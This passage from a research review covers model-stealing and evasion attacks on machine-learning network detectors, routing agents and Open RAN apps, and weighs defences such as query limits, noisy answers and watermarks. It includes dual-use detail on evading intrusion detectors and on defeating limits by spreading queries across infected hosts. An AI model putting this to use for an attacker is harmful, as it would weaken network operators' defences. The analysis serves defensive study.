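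Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on recorded traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over small devices and uses them to flood other machines. They padded the flood packets and delayed the packets that scan for new victims. They report an average success rate of 94.31% in the abstract, but write in the text that both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. These rates measure evasion. The researchers also say the copy can "perfectly mimic" the target, but give no figure for how closely it does.

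The target's alarm threshold also affects the result. The researchers' own rebuild of Kitsune performed well at any threshold from 0.1 to 10, and they chose 1. A threshold of 0.1 would have raised few extra false alarms, but changed packets would have needed a much smaller error to avoid detection. The paper doesn't report how many would have avoided it at that threshold.

The evasive scan may also have been much slower than the original, which matters for malware that needs to spread. Qiu and colleagues discarded delayed packets that would have fallen after the end of the recording. After this and the reordering, 219,820 of the dataset's 764,137 packets remained.

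Dropping packets from a camera's stream also made normal video traffic look malicious. Kitsune flagged many normal packets when 30% of the stream was dropped, and almost all of them at 50%. An attacker hardly needs a copy of the model for this, because losing half the packets already damages the video, and a good anomaly detector arguably should raise an alarm when that happens.

The attacker behind the 94.31% figure had a recording device in the network, the detector's published design and a tenth of its training data. That is much more than black-box access, although Yasarathna and Le-Khac cite the figure as evidence that detectors are highly susceptible to evasion even under black-box conditions.

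In 2024, Moreira, Rocha and colleagues copied intrusion detectors by querying them, in *Roubo de Modelo para Ataque Adversarial em Sistemas de Detecção de Intrusão*. The detectors answered only 0 for benign or 1 for malicious, and the tests used two public datasets and several common algorithms. To make fewer queries, they created extra training records by mixing real ones or adding noise, and gave these the labels of the originals. Some of those labels would be wrong near the boundary between benign and malicious traffic.

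They also asked whether a copy as accurate as the original relies on the same features, which an attacker needs to know to plan evasion. They compared the 15 most important features of each pair of models and report at least 10% more agreement than with the earlier methods.

This comparison requires more queries, because the attacker estimates a feature's importance by swapping its values between records and checking how the target's output changes. That is easy when the target accepts a table of numbers, but an ordinary host can't send a flow with one feature swapped and the others unchanged.

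### An application that reads the answers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that copied an SDN traffic detector, a learned routing policy or a model inside a switch. The nearest evidence comes from mobile networks, where applications on a radio controller share measurements.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, put a malicious application on such a controller. It recorded another application's inputs and decisions, then trained a copy on them. The attacker used the copy to design small changes to the victim's input data. Some of the victim's decisions take as little as 10 milliseconds, which is too short to design a new change for each input, so the researchers also prepared single changes that worked on many inputs.

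Researchers tested the attack on an application that recognises radio interference, using a real LTE and 5G testbed, and on a power-saving application, using an emulator. They report that it worked about as well as white-box attacks, including against models hardened with adversarial training. Operators check an application's certificate and signature before installing it, but these checks don't reveal malicious code that stays inactive until later.

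A malicious application on an SDN controller could do something similar if it can read both the traffic statistics and the flow rules that the detector installs. At 100 new flows a second, it would collect 54,100 labelled examples in about nine minutes without sending a packet or having an address blocked. Most of these would be routine benign flows, which reveal little about the detector's decision boundary. Still, the application would avoid most of the difficulties an ordinary host faces.

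### Routing policies and models inside switches

Copying a control agent means imitating its actions. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) did this for Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker first identified the target's learning algorithm from its behaviour, then trained the copy against a second network that learned to distinguish the copy's actions from the target's. Copies earned rewards similar to the target's when they used the same family of algorithms, but rarely did well otherwise. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) used imitation to prepare attacks that falsify the states an agent observes, much like the false readings that misled Han and colleagues' agents.

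A copy that earns similar rewards to the original model may not match its decisions closely. Han and colleagues' two agents preserved 21 and 20 nodes but isolated slightly different sets of machines, so an attacker who used one agent to predict the other's choices would sometimes be wrong.

Network researchers also use imitation for ordinary training. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (2026) first trains its router to copy a shortest-path method, which supplies the correct action at every step. *ARM-IRL* (2025) imitated a trained rerouting agent, which took at least 150,000 recorded steps on one test network. An attacker would need about 42 hours to watch that many steps if the agent made one decision a second, or 104 days if it made one a minute. The operator might retrain the agent before the 104 days were up.

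Both studies also relied on access that an outside attacker wouldn't have. In *ARM-IRL*, the original agent corrected the copy during training. An outside attacker can't query a routing agent about arbitrary situations, and sees only the delay on a few flows, not the load on every link. The attacker might learn when the agent reroutes those flows, but that is much less than a copy of the policy.

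Models inside programmable switches may be easier to copy because they have to be simple. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) describes several that use decision trees or random forests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) copied models of these types, in some cases with perfect fidelity, but on personal and criminal-justice data, not traffic. The target also supplied counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. A switch doesn't normally provide these. A host could approximate them with binary searches, but each would take several queries.

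An attacker who controls the switch might not need queries at all. *Genos* (2024) converts an operator's anomaly detector into simple rules that a switch can store in its tables. Anyone who can read those tables can read the switch's version of the model. (Switch researchers sometimes call this conversion "model extraction" too, but no theft is involved.)

### Query limits

*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) defines a query limit as a fixed number of queries that each user can make in a given period. Automatic blocking already imposes a strict limit, since each address gets only one positive answer. The operator could also limit how many new flows a host can start.

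With a limit of ten new flows a minute, one host would need almost four days to send 54,100 queries, but 100 infected hosts would need only 54 minutes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for online models, where an attacker divides the queries among many accounts. The limit would also disrupt normal use, especially in offices whose computers share one public address, because opening one web page can start dozens of connections.

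### Noisy answers

The network already gives an attacker only coarse answers. An operator could also make them less reliable by changing some of the detector's decisions at random. This might only slightly alter the scores from an online image classifier, but a detector that blocks traffic and has 5% of its decisions changed would drop one in 20 legitimate flows and let through one in 20 of the attacks it detects.

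The attacker can get around this by repeating queries. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Errors can also show up in the results of a binary search. In the earlier example, a false block at 512 would make the attacker search below 512, where all nine remaining queries would get through. The search would end right next to 512, so the attacker would have good reason to test that rate again.

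The operator could make repeating an input useless by always giving it the same false answer. An adaptive attacker can then send slightly different versions of the input and average the answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a smoothing attack and describes it as a way around defences that alter a model's output. In a network, small variations are easy to send, but the attacker may lose an address with each extra query.

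Delaying the block is less harmful to legitimate users. If the controller collects detections and blocks the sources together every few minutes, the attacker finds it harder to tell which flow caused which block. But real attacks continue during the delay.

### Detecting the queries

An operator can look for traffic that suggests someone is copying the model. *HODA* (2021) detects copying of online classifiers by measuring how hard a user's inputs are to classify. A controller could do something similar with the traffic measurements it already collects. In the binary search above, the attacker sends traffic at a series of rates that close in on one value, which is unusual for a single host.

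If the attacker sends each query from a different address, the pattern doesn't appear in the traffic from any single address. The controller could group traffic by switch port instead, which would catch one machine that forges many addresses but would miss a group of infected machines on different ports. False alarms are also likely, because ordinary TCP connections search for a limit too, speeding up until packets go missing and then slowing down.

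An alarm doesn't stop the copying unless the operator acts on it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on model stealing and its defences, and concludes that attackers can fool many defences and that others work only under specific conditions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes a conflict between protecting a model and keeping the service useful.

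Regular retraining, which many operators already do, makes an attacker's copy out of date without disturbing traffic, but only where the new model's decisions differ from the old one's. If a botnet's traffic gets through both versions, retraining does not hinder the attacker.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone copied a model. The owner makes the model respond unusually to secret inputs, and arranges its other answers so that a copy will respond to the secret inputs in the same way. The owner can then test a suspected copy with those inputs.

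Xu and colleagues compared their own watermark, Neural Honeytrace, with four earlier ones on image classifiers. The table shows how often each watermark appeared in the copy when the attacker did nothing to counter it and when the attacker averaged answers. The last column gives the accuracy of the copy made by averaging.

| Watermark | No countermeasure | Averaged answers | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
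| DAWN | 49.1% | 6.5% | 85.1% |
| EWE | 39.9% | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| Composite Backdoor | 43.8% | 10.8% | 85.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 15.6% | 87.7% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 68.8% | 83.8% |

Averaging removed most of the four earlier watermarks, and the copies remained useful. The Neural Honeytrace watermark survived, though the attacker in this test knew only what type of defence it was. The attacker's copy was still 83.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% for the protected original, so the watermark didn't prevent the theft.

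A weak watermark also takes many queries to prove. The paper gives the number as:

*N* = 2(*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)²/*d*²

Here *d* is the watermark's success rate, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ depend on the rates of false accusations and missed copies the owner will accept. With a false-accusation rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a copy, a success rate of 10% requires 7,730 queries. On a harder image dataset, Neural Honeytrace's lowest success rate was 25.6%. The paper gives 590 as the number of queries needed to prove ownership at that rate, but its own formula gives about 1,180. The figures for the other watermarks are also half what the formula gives, so the comparison between watermarks still holds.

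A watermark might help a vendor whose competitor sells a copied detector, because the vendor can buy the product and test it. It is much less useful against someone who keeps a private copy to practise evasion, because the operator cannot query that copy. Watermarking also requires the detector to misclassify some inputs deliberately. If those inputs match traffic a host can send, an attacker who discovers them has a backdoor.
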